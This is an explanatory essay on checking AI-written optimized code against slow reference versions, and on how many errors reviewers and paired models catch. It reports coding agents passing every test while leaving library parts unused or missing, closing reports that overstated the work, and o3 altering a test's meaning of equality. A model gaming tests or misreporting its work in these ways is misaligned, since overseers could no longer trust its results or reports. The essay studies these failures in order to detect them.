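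The agents were two versions of GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. Each worked under three sets of instructions, three times each, for a total of 18 runs. In the first set, the agent had no access to the tests. In the second, it could run them as often as it liked and see the name of each test and whether it had passed, but not the code. The instructions told it to use the tests "as a development aid, not as the goal". The third set gave the same access but left out that warning, along with some other guidance. These were the scores out of 222:

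| Instructions | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 177, 165, 189 | 148, 166, 173 |
| Tests, with the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 221, 222, 161 |
| Tests, without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 222, 221, 221 |

In the run that scored 161, the agent had access to the tests but never ran them. In the other 11 runs with access, the agents matched the reference almost perfectly.

Without the tests, the agents wrote usable libraries but missed between 33 and 74 of the 222 behaviors. They tested their own work, mostly with small checks of individual functions, which rarely show what happens when someone clicks and drags in a browser. In one run, Claude considered a fuller browser test but decided against it because its existing tests "cover the logic", and the library failed 33 of the browser tests.

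Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that access to the tests solved the problem. Ma and colleagues then looked at whether the demonstration pages actually used the libraries. They examined four parts that have to keep track of something while the user works: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around with the keyboard. In seven of the 12 runs with access to the tests, at least one part was missing from the library, or was there but unused:

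| Run | Score | Parts unused | Parts missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, without the warning | 222 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude, without the warning | 222 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5, with the warning | 221 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5, with the warning | 222 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5, without the warning | 222 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5, without the warning | 221 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5, without the warning | 221 | 0 | 3 |

In these seven runs, the agent had put the behavior directly into the demonstration page, which worked, so the tests passed. But in six of them, a programmer who installed the library to get a sortable table would have received either no sorting code or sorting code that the 222 tests had never run. In the seventh, only the library's code for selecting rows went unused.

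### Disabling the library

Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling parts of the libraries and running the tests again. Column resizing shows how it works. In one of GPT-5.5's runs, the library had a function for setting a column's width, but the demonstration page had its own, which amounted to this:

```
resizeColumn(column, change):
    column.width = max(column.minWidth, column.width + change)
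```

If a column is 150 pixels wide with a minimum width of 80, and the user drags its edge 100 pixels to the left, the library's function sets the width to 80. A browser test can check that the column is 80 pixels wide, but not which function set the width. Ma and colleagues therefore replaced the body of the library's function with code that does nothing, and all 29 resizing tests still passed.

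They did the same to every unused part, and to three parts that the demonstration pages did use:

| Part disabled | Did the page use it? | Tests passed before | Tests passed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing, GPT-5.5 | no | 29 of 29 | 29 of 29 |
| Resizing, Claude | yes | 29 of 29 | 17 of 29 |
| Keyboard navigation, Claude | yes | 34 of 34 | 19 of 34 |
| Keyboard navigation, GPT-5.5 | yes | 34 of 34 | 27 of 34 |

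For the other 11 unused parts, the number of passing tests didn't change either. The three comparison cases show that disabling a part does make tests fail if the page depends on it.

This is close to mutation testing. When Valsorda broke an instruction in Go's assembly and the tests still passed, he had found a case that the tests didn't cover. Here the tests covered resizing well but ran different code, so the score of 222 doesn't show whether the unused code worked.

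The agents' closing messages would not have helped a reviewer much. In the run with four missing parts, GPT-5.5 reported that it had implemented the table with "standalone table primitives, sorting, selection, resizing", but it had written a single file of 1,758 lines and no library. In another run, it reported that it had delivered services for selection, sorting and column sizing. Ma and colleagues count this as a false report too. That seems a little harsh, since the services existed, but the message omitted that the page that passed the tests never used them.

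Ma and colleagues distinguish this from the cheating that METR found. The tests were fair, the agents could not see the tests' code, and a correct library with a page that used it would have passed them all. Claude produced that in four of its six runs with the tests, but even then it left out things the tests didn't measure. The three libraries it wrote without the tests all came with unit tests and the file needed to publish the library as a package, while none of the six it wrote with access to the tests had either.

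The experiment covers one task, two models and one company's tool, with three runs for each combination, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it happens elsewhere. The two sets of instructions that gave access to the tests differed in several ways, so it is unclear whether the warning caused the difference in Claude's behavior. The warning made little difference for GPT-5.5, which left parts unused in both runs where it had the warning and ran the tests.

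The scores for the six libraries written without the tests are also less certain than the others. Ma and colleagues had to write a demonstration page for each of these libraries, and a page can supply behavior that the library lacks. They found one page that did this, and correcting it lowered the score from 170 to 148. They estimate that the remaining errors affect at most eight tests per run, much less than the gap between the two groups. According to an appendix, one of the six libraries had no code for arrow-key navigation, but the main results list no missing parts for it. Agents without the tests may therefore also leave out parts of a library, although their low scores give some warning.

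A team could turn the method used by Ma and colleagues into a routine check by disabling each part of a library in turn and rejecting the library if the tests still pass. The instructions could also require the demonstration page to use the library, which Ma and colleagues left the agents to infer. The researchers tried neither change. An agent that knew about the check might build the library properly, or it might add just enough calls to the library that disabling it makes some tests fail.

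## Coding agents that write the reference or the checks themselves

The agents that Ma and colleagues studied at Microsoft had a finished table to match. Teams writing new software often have no such target, so they may ask one agent to write both the reference and the optimized version.

Language models can often write a correct slow program for a problem even when they can't write a correct fast one. *ALGO* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) showed this with an early version of ChatGPT. In one of its problems, a mechanic of rank *r* needs *r* · *n*² minutes to repair *n* cars, and the program has to find the shortest time in which a group of mechanics can repair all the cars. With three cars and mechanics of ranks 4 and 1, the first should repair one car and the second two, so that both finish after 4 minutes. A brute-force program finds this by trying every way to divide the cars. A fast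 program could, for example, guess a time, calculate how many cars the mechanics could repair in that time, and adjust the guess.

ChatGPT did much better when it could ignore speed:

| Problem collection | Correct brute-force programs | Correct efficient programs |
|---|---|---|
| LeetCode | 88.5% | 41.2% |
| CodeContests | 72.0% | 7.9% |
| HumanEval | 70.1% | 72.5% |

Most HumanEval problems need no clever algorithm, so there was little to gain. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) gives a later example, a card puzzle that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not solve directly but could solve by brute force. By then models had started to write brute-force programs without being told to. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that o3 often wrote one to check its fast program.

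In *AutoCode*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had a model invent contest problems and write a fast and a brute-force solution to each. They kept a problem only if the two solutions agreed on every test. Of the problems that passed, 94 percent were correct. This filter is useful, but the other 6 percent were flawed even though the two solutions agreed.

### How often two versions fail together

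Suppose the reference and the optimized version each give a wrong answer on 1 percent of inputs. Let *p* be that 1 percent, and let *q* be the chance that one version is wrong on an input where the other is wrong. Both are then wrong on a fraction *p* · *q* of all inputs:

| *q* | Both versions wrong |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 1 input in 10,000 |
| 20% | 1 input in 500 |
| 100% (same misunderstanding) | 1 input in 100 |

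If the errors are independent, *q* equals *p* and the fraction is *p*². If both versions come from the same misunderstanding, the fraction rises toward *p*, and the comparison catches almost no errors. The comparison can still catch a joint error if the two wrong answers differ, but they can't differ on a yes-or-no question.

Two versions written without any communication can still fail on the same inputs more often than chance would predict, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 98 percent of inputs cause no trouble and each version has an even chance of failing on each of the rest. Each version is then wrong on 1 percent of all inputs. Both are wrong on a quarter of the hard inputs, or 0.5 percent of all inputs, which is 50 times the 0.01 percent expected if their errors were independent.

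### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers cared about this long before coding agents because of N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. The Airbus A310 used a form of N-version programming in which two programs controlled its flaps. If their results differed too much, the system disconnected.

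*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple antimissile system. The program took up to 100 radar points, checked 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and produced 241 yes-or-no results. Each student got 15 examples with answers, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted "gold program" from an earlier project.

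Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 percent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, while the test statistic implies that this would have happened about 126 times if the failures were independent. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed.

In one pair of programs, version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from California, failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on about 0.3 of the 1,000,000 inputs (323 × 936 / 1,000,000). But version 20 failed on all 323 inputs on which version 8 failed. If a team had used version 20 as the reference for version 8, the comparison would have reported the 613 inputs on which only the reference was wrong. It would have reported the 323 inputs on which both were wrong only where their results differed.

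Some of the shared mistakes were in geometry. A program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by computing the angle at one of them. If they do, the angle is 180 degrees when that point lies between the others and 0 when it lies at an end. More than one student forgot one of these cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The cosines of 179 and 180 degrees are about −0.9998 and −1, so a comparison with limited precision can treat two different angles as equal. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused either mistake.

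Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected. They blamed casual development methods, student programmers and inadequate testing. In their own experiment at UCLA, they had removed 82 faults from six programs before accepting them, and only one pair of faults was identical.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults does not test whether programs fail independently. They also said that the UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. Their best answer to the critics was a NASA-led study of 20 more programs, in which failures again were not independent. One of the critics took part in that study, and its programmers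 used a method closely related to UCLA's.

The critics were right that small student programs can't show how well the method works elsewhere, but Knight and Leveson had claimed only that independence failed for their problem. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability life-critical software needs. US aviation rules, for example, in practice allow about one critical failure in a billion hours of operation, or about 114,000 years.

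### Shared mistakes among language models

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with 23 language models running in five agent tools, including Claude Code and Codex. Each model tried to write the program from the original specification in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those 48 programs made no errors on a million further inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

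Many of the programs with errors shared one mistake. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. For example, a circle of radius 5 around (5, 0) contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but the circle that passes through all three has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, the correct answer is yes, but these programs return no.

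Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The ambiguity they describe about angles is real, but the question about the circle seems clear, and the agents got the geometry wrong.

Their data also show how much a second agent might help. The 48 programs form 1,128 pairs, and in 121 of these the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs, so comparing them would probably have revealed nothing in a million tests. When both programs had errors, their failures matched exactly in 65 percent of pairs from the same tool and 55 percent of pairs from different tools. Changing the programming language didn't remove the problem either.

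Ron and colleagues nevertheless recommend N-version programming, because majority votes among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Voting worked well against errors that only one program made. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed 419 times.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of mixing models on a broader set of tasks. They used 12 models, many of them small or old by now, and 224 contest problems chosen to be neither too easy nor too hard. After discarding programs that failed basic tests, they calculated how much a majority vote among three programs would improve reliability if failures were independent, and how much it actually did. Groups from a single model achieved 27 percent of the improvement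 expected under independence, and mixed groups achieved 44 percent. With five programs, the figures were 24 and 44 percent. Asking for unconventional solutions made almost no difference. On edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, the programs' failures coincided even more.

Mixing models therefore helps, but it gives less than half the benefit that independence would. It can also mean using a worse model. The single-model groups of three were right slightly more often than the mixed groups, 92 percent of the time compared with 90, probably because the better models contributed more of the programs.

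Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. When two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time expected by chance. On another leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Some of the agreement could come from mistakes in the answer key, and the pattern may not hold for code. If it does, better models will make fewer mistakes, but a larger fraction of those mistakes will be shared.

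A model can also be wrong about a fact that the code depends on. Zietsman (2026) planted bugs in short functions and asked language models to review them without a specification. Claude found all five textbook bugs in every run. A later test used industry-specific rules, including the fuel an aircraft must keep in reserve, which is 30 minutes' worth for jets and 45 for piston aircraft. When Zietsman swapped the two numbers, Gemini caught the error in all five runs, but Claude and OpenAI's Codex never did, and Claude stated the swapped numbers as the official rule. None of the four reviewers caught a violation of a rule about medical diagnosis codes. These experiments are tiny, and their bugs were chosen to make a point. Still, an agent that gets the fuel rule wrong would presumably write the error into both the reference and the optimized version.

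Tests written by the same agent have this weakness too. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), an agent writes tests and code together and revises both. Most of the attempts that failed the project's tests passed all of the agent's own tests.

### Checks that copy the reference

An agent might do better if it had a written requirement to check the code against. *SPECGUARDBENCH* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 291 tasks from 13 Python projects. In each task, the agent receives a project's code, a reference implementation and one requirement from the project's documentation. It must write an input generator and checks that accept any program that meets the requirement and reject any program that breaks it. The instructions tell the agent to follow the requirement rather than the reference, and don't reveal whether the reference is correct.

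In one task, from the astronomy library astropy, a function must raise a `TypeError` unless its input is `None`, a string or a `Cosmology` object. The faulty program also accepts numbers. The project's own tests missed this because they never passed the function a number. GPT-5.6-sol, running in Codex, solved the task with a generator that mixed allowed and forbidden values and a check that required the error only for the forbidden ones.

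Zhong and colleagues made the faulty programs in three steps:

1. Claude Opus 5 split the documentation of each feature into single requirements. For each requirement, it changed the correct program to break that requirement and no other.
2. The changed program had to pass the project's existing tests. Opus also had to supply inputs on which its behavior differed from the original's.
3. GPT-5.6-sol judged three times whether the program broke only the intended requirement, and the majority decided.

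The valid alternatives came from the same collection. A program that breaks only requirement B still meets requirement A, so a check for A should accept it. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 tasks by hand and confirmed these decisions in 98 percent of the tasks.

The researchers call an agent's checks faithful if they reject the faulty program and accept both the original and the valid alternatives. No agent achieved this on more than 63 percent of the tasks:

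| Agent's model | Rejected the faulty program | Rejected a valid program | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% |

The project's tests had already failed to catch every one of these faults, so ordinary bugs should be easier to find. Opus missed more of the faults than any other model, even though it had planted them. Better inputs would have helped only partly. When Zhong and colleagues substituted inputs known to expose the fault, the checks by Opus and DeepSeek still missed about three quarters of the faults they had missed before.

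The middle column probably makes the agents look worse than they are. Each valid alternative breaks some other requirement of the same feature, so a check that rejects it tests more than it was meant to but may have caught a real bug, which a team testing the whole feature would want to know about.

A second experiment avoids most of this difficulty. For 100 of the tasks, Zhong and colleagues gave the agents the faulty program as the reference, with the same written requirement. These are the results with the correct reference and then with the faulty one:

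| Agent's model | Faithful | Rejected the faulty program | Rejected the correct program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 65% → 46% | 83% → 78% | 4% → 29% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52% → 21% | 66% → 33% | 4% → 31% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% → 28% | 70% → 67% | 15% → 41% |
| GLM-5.3 | 68% → 39% | 75% → 44% | 0% → 12% |

The faulty reference reduced the share of faithful checks by 19 to 31 percentage points. The correct program meets every requirement, so there was no good reason to reject it.

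The agents made different mistakes when their checks rejected the reference. Opus and GLM usually concluded that the checks were wrong, and their final checks often accepted the faulty program. GPT-5.6-sol and DeepSeek usually concluded that the reference was wrong. They found nearly as many faults as before, but their checks enforced conditions that weren't in the requirement, and so rejected the correct program much more often.

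If an agent writes a wrong reference and then writes checks while looking at it, passing those checks is weak evidence that the reference is right, even if the agent also had the correct requirement in front of it. This matters for anyone who hopes to review only the reference and its tests.

### Making the reference more independent

A team can prevent the agent from editing the reference, the comparison and the input generator. METR found good evidence that this is necessary when it caught o3 changing the meaning of "equal" in a test. Restricting what the agent can read may matter too. In one of Zietsman's experiments, Gemini's tool found the specification on the disk and read it before reviewing the code, so he had to repeat the test in a sandbox. But locking files does not help with an honest misunderstanding, and the programs with the wrong circle agreed with each other without any tampering.

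Having another model write the reference from the specification alone addresses misunderstandings directly. Nogueira and colleagues' measurements support this but show a limited benefit. It seems sensible to keep the second model from seeing the optimized code, because the agents in SpecGuardBench strongly followed the code they saw. None of these experiments measured the effect of that precaution separately.

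The second model can also use a different method, such as brute force. A brute-force program is unlikely to repeat a mistake in a clever algorithm, although both can be based on the same misreading of the problem. The results from *ALGO* and *AutoCode* support using brute force where the problem allows it.

*When Specifications Conflict* (2026) separates the work further by having a model write the references without writing tests, and later propose only the test inputs. The system runs the references to get the expected outputs, so the model can't miscalculate them. However, *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) points out that running a reference on an input doesn't show that the input is valid.

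*AutoCode* therefore also generates a program that rejects invalid inputs. The model writes 10 valid inputs and 30 that are almost valid, then three candidate programs, and the system keeps the candidate that classifies the most inputs correctly. The choice of valid inputs also matters. In *ALGO*, 88.5 percent of the LeetCode references were right, but checking other programs against them gave the same result as LeetCode only 75 percent of the time, probably in part because the tests limited each input to ten items.

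Examples from outside the agent's work can expose a misunderstanding that every model shares. Engineering practice strongly supports this. For example, Arm found mistakes in its specification with its existing test suite. Zhou and colleagues compared their generated tests' verdicts with official contest judgments on 7,538 older problems, and the two agreed 91 percent of the time. The tests wrongly rejected 14 percent of correct programs, which would have been hard to notice without the official judgments.

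The examples have to include difficult cases. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has only about an 8 percent chance of failing at least one of 200 random tests, which is why so many faulty programs passed the acceptance tests. One example with three points almost in a line, like the one above, would have exposed the mistake about circles.

The remaining option is for a person to write or approve the reference before the agent writes the optimized version. A person may know the fuel rule or the intended purpose when no model does. In Zietsman's experiments, scenarios written in advance caught every planted bug, but their author knew where the bugs were. People also make the same mistakes as each other, as the students did in 1986. SpecGuardBench's results suggest that a person should at least settle the requirement and a few difficult examples before the agent writes any code.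 None of these studies measured how often a person asked only to approve an agent's reference notices that it is wrong.

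## How much people can review and what a reference leaves unexplained

A person who approves an agent's reference is reviewing a short program they didn't write. No published study seems to have tested whether people find more mistakes in a reference than in the optimized code it specifies. The closest evidence comes from studies of how fast reviewers read, how well they judge short pieces of code, and how they handle AI-written code.

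### Reading speed and faults found

Reviewers find more defects when they read slowly. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analyzed two sets of programs, 371 and 246, whose developers had reviewed their own work. Reading speed affected the share of defects the developers found, even after accounting for differences in ability. At the pace the paper recommends, 200 lines an hour or less, code reviews found more than half of the defects but still missed many.

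A 2006 study at Cisco led to similar advice. Smart Bear Software, which sells a code-review tool, collected data on 2,500 reviews by 50 developers. In an article on CMCrossroads, it recommends reading at most 200 to 400 lines at a time, no faster than 500 lines an hour, and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. According to a passage quoted on mikeconley.ca, reviewers who read faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per line than average in 87 percent of cases. This evidence is weaker because the study could count only the defects that reviewers found. A large change may simply have had fewer defects per line.

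Still, 200 lines an hour is a reasonable figure to plan with. At that speed, reviewing the 1.1 million lines of assembly in OpenBLAS would take about 5,500 hours. A reviewer who did two 90-minute sessions every working day would need more than seven years.

### Clear code and short code

Several experiments suggest that how code is written affects how well people understand it. In *What Makes Code Hard to Understand?*, Hansen, Goldstone and Lumsdaine (2013) asked programmers to predict the exact output of ten small Python programs, each with slightly different versions. Seemingly insignificant changes in notation had large effects on accuracy and speed. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) used a similar task with deliberately obscured code, including misleading names. People generally took longer and made more mistakes, though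 heavier obfuscation did not always worsen their performance.

Naming the algorithm helps too. *Providing Information About Implemented Algorithms Improves Program Comprehension* (Neumüller, 2025) reports an experiment with 56 participants in which one group received code with labels that named and described its algorithms. The labels raised the median comprehension score by about 23 percent without changing how long people took. Adding such a comment to a reference would take almost no effort. Choosing a style for the reference is harder, because research on which style to follow is contradictory, according to *Recommending Code Understandability Improvements based on Code Reviews* (2021).

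None of these experiments shows how much a reviewer gains by reading the reference. To find out, researchers could plant the same mistake in a plain loop like `count_slow` and a fast version like `count_fast`, give each version to a different group of reviewers, and compare how often each group notices it.

Even short code can be hard to judge. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) describes an experiment in which 86 Python programmers each saw ten small functions and had to decide whether the assertion accompanying each one was correct. An assertion is a line or so of code stating something that should be true of the function's result.

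In one of the paper's examples, a function checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some threshold. The assertion requires that, if the answer is yes, the list contains two numbers *i* and *j* that are closer than the threshold, with *i* ≠ *j*. That last condition compares the numbers themselves instead of their positions, which is an easy mistake to miss. For the list (2, 2) and a threshold of 0.5, the function correctly answers yes, but the assertion fails because the two numbers are equal.

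The programmers correctly judged 74 percent of the correct assertions but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, which is about as well as guessing. They were about equally confident in both cases. Explanations in English didn't help overall. Programmers given bad explanations were less accurate than those given good ones, and more confident than those given none. Assertions fit a lot of logic into one line, so a reference with ordinary loops may be easier to judge. Even so, anyone who approves an agent's reference after a quick look risks missing errors.

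Machine-checked proofs can catch some of what reviewers miss. *AuXSpec* (2026) includes 300 small programming problems with reference programs and formal specifications. Human reviewers found errors in 21 of them, and a proof exposed an error in one more. Human review and attempts at proof both found the error in only three of the 14 problems with wrong specifications.

### Reviewing AI-written changes

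The case for reading less code has become stronger because there is much more of it to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before they become part of the project. The study's data cover 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

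The company reached its target in the tenth month. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Human review became less common and less detailed:

| Share of pull requests | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
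| Reviewed automatically | 19% | 84% |

The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, still well below Cisco's limit, so individual changes stayed small enough to review. The problem was their number, which rose from about 21 pull requests a month per active developer to 44. If every pull request were of median size, the time needed to read one developer's work at 200 lines an hour would have risen from 3.7 hours a month to 13.5.

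He and his colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that engineers later reversed. This is some evidence that lighter review did no sudden harm, but they point out that the measure misses many defects and all maintainability problems.

Open-source projects show a similar decline. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined projects from 224 organizations that develop AI. Among changes that people reviewed, the number of human comments per thousand lines fell between early 2024 and June 2026, to 36 percent of its earlier level for changes with traces of AI use and 46 percent for the others. These figures suggest that reviewers paid less attention, but they don't prove it, because cleaner code might need fewer comments.

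Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large GitHub collection received no review, and that AI agents did much of the reviewing in the rest. But human reviewers don't seem careless about AI-written code once they start reading it. In the conversations studied in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), they went through 11.8 percent more rounds when the code was AI-generated. Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) also said they initially trusted AI-generated changes less.

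That caution doesn't necessarily lead to a better review. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) describes an eye-tracking experiment in which 32 practitioners reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labeled some passages as the work of a language model. Participants looked at the labeled passages for up to 60 percent longer but did not scan the code any more closely. The experiment did not measure whether they found more faults. The files averaged 77 lines and participants had ten minutes for each, so even participants who used all the time were reading about 460 lines an hour.

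In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 percent of respondents had used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. Given what Kaufman and Murali found about explanations, it would be better to measure whether this helps than to assume it does.

### When a reference saves reading time

Suppose a reference has 300 lines, and the code that generates inputs and compares results has 400. A reviewer who reads 200 lines an hour needs 3.5 hours to read both. Whether this takes less time than reviewing the fast code depends on how much fast code there is. The table compares ten processor-specific versions of 2,000 lines each with a single fast version of 1,000 lines. In both cases, suppose that over a year programmers rewrite a quarter of the fast code, add 100 lines of tests and leave the reference unchanged.

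| Hours of reading | Ten fast versions | One fast version |
|---|---|---|
| All the fast code, once | 100 | 5 |
| A year of changes to it | 25 | 1.25 |
| **Total for the fast code** | **125** | **6.25** |
| Reference and tests, once | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| A year of changes to them | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Total for the reference and tests** | **4** | **4** |

The reference saves the reviewer 121 hours if there are ten versions but only about two hours if there is one, and someone has to write and maintain it. If the required behavior also changes every month, and each change affects 100 lines of the reference and 100 lines of tests, the reviewer spends another 12 hours reading instead of half an hour. The total of 15.5 hours is still far below the 125 hours for ten versions, but more than twice the 6.25 hours for one.

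A reference saves the most review work when it has many fast versions, rarely changes and is much shorter than the code it specifies. Video decoding fits well because a filter can stay fixed for the life of the format while each new processor family needs more assembly. dav1d has over five times as much assembly as C, and much of the C is not reference code. A short reference can be worthwhile even with a single fast version, as with ShardStore, whose reference models were about 1 percent as long as the implementation.

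The example probably understates the saving, because people are likely to read assembly more slowly than a plain loop. But it assumes the comparison is good enough to replace reading the fast code.

A team could spend some of the saved time having more than one person read the reference. If each reader independently found half of the mistakes, three readers would find seven-eighths of them, in a combined 10.5 hours instead of 3.5. They would probably find fewer, since people tend to overlook the same things, just as the students in 1986 made the same mistakes in geometry.

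### Two versions of Python's library

A rule for Python's standard library shows the work involved in keeping two versions of the same code. Many of the library's modules exist both in Python and in faster C. PEP 399, which Brett Cannon wrote in 2011, requires every new module to have a version in plain Python, and any C version to pass the same tests. Cannon wanted other implementations of Python, such as PyPy, to be able to use the library without the C code, but the rule also gives each C module a readable reference.

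The tests for `heapq`, a module that keeps the smallest item of a list at the front, load it twice, once with the C code and once with only the Python code. Cannon used this module to show how the two versions can differ. The C version reports a type error if it isn't given an actual list, while the Python version accepts any object with the right methods and reports a different error if one is missing. A custom list-like object could therefore work with the Python version but fail with the C version.

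The rule doesn't require a Python version of a module that wraps an existing C library, such as the database module `sqlite3`, or of one that was already in the standard library, such as `itertools`, which is entirely in C. The developers can also exempt other modules. Among newer modules, `zoneinfo`, for time zones, has both Python and C versions, but `contextvars`, which joined the library in 2018, has only a short Python file that imports the C code.

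When code has both a Python and a C version, a programmer who adds a feature usually has to write it twice, and a mistake in the shared design has to be fixed in both. The C version replaces the Python version automatically, so ordinary users rarely run the Python code and are unlikely to notice its bugs. PyPy uses the Python code, which gives the developers a reason to maintain it. ShardStore's models likewise have a second use, replacing real components in tests. A reference that serves only reviewers may be harder to keep up to date.

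Coding agents can make the second version much less work to write, but someone still has to review it, and the two versions may share mistakes.

### What the triple loop doesn't explain

Someone who reads a reference learns what the fast version computes, but not how. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen discovered that two 2-by-2 matrices can be multiplied with seven multiplications instead of the eight that the triple loop uses. His method looks like this:

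```
m1 = (a11 + a22) * (b11 + b22)
m2 = (a21 + a22) * b11
m3 = a11 * (b12 - b22)
m4 = a22 * (b21 - b11)
m5 = (a11 + a12) * b22
m6 = (a21 - a11) * (b11 + b12)
m7 = (a12 - a22) * (b21 + b22)

c11 = m1 + m4 - m5 + m7      c12 = m3 + m5
c21 = m2 + m4                c22 = m1 - m2 + m3 + m6
```

Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The seven products are 65, 35, −2, 8, 24, 22 and −30. They combine into a matrix with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), and the triple loop gives the same result. The entries can be blocks of a larger matrix, so a program can apply the same method at every level and save more work as the matrices grow.

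A tester can use the triple loop to check this method, or one that an AI system invented, on any number of matrices. But a person who read only the loop would not learn that seven multiplications are enough, or why, and so could not judge whether the idea might work elsewhere.

The loop doesn't help much with repairs either. Suppose a programmer types a plus sign instead of the minus sign in `m6`. The product becomes 44, and the last entry becomes 72 instead of 50. The comparison shows that this entry is wrong. Four products contribute to it, and three of them also contribute to correct entries, so the mistake is probably in `m6`. Working this out requires the fast version's formulas, which are not in the reference.

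A team that has never read its fast code would therefore have to start reading it when something breaks. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, measured how much harder it is to find faults in unfamiliar code. Each of 35 participants wrote one short Java method alone and another with a language model's help, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted four faults in each of the first two methods, and five in a prepared version of the third:

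| Code | Faults found | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with a language model | 80% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

The extra fault accounts for some of the additional time, but not most of it. The participants knew they were looking for faults and had only one short method to search, yet they missed a third of the faults in unfamiliar code. However, using the language model cut the average time to write a method from about 25 minutes to 15, which saved far more time than people lost in finding the faults. Working with unfamiliar code may therefore be worthwhile until it needs a difficult repair.

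Bodkin and colleagues think companies that develop advanced AI should test for this kind of gap. Under their proposal, independent auditors would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain its design and behavior without help from AI. If those people couldn't, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work. Someone who had read only the reference could say what a fast kernel computes but would have trouble explaining its implementation, which the proposal expects people to understand deeply.

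### Work without a slow equivalent

Bodkin and colleagues' audits would also cover changes to how a company trains its models. For many of these changes, no slow program gives the right answer. Suppose a model parameter is 1 and the slope computed from the training data is 0.5. The old training method subtracts one-tenth of the slope, giving 0.95, and a new method subtracts one-twentieth, giving 0.975. The results are meant to differ, so the old program can't be a reference for the new one.

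A team could write a slow, clear version of the new method and check that the fast version gives the same result, 0.975. A match would show that the fast code implements the method correctly, but not that the method trains a better model. To find that out, the team has to train models with both the old and new methods and compare their performance, preferably over several runs, because training involves chance.

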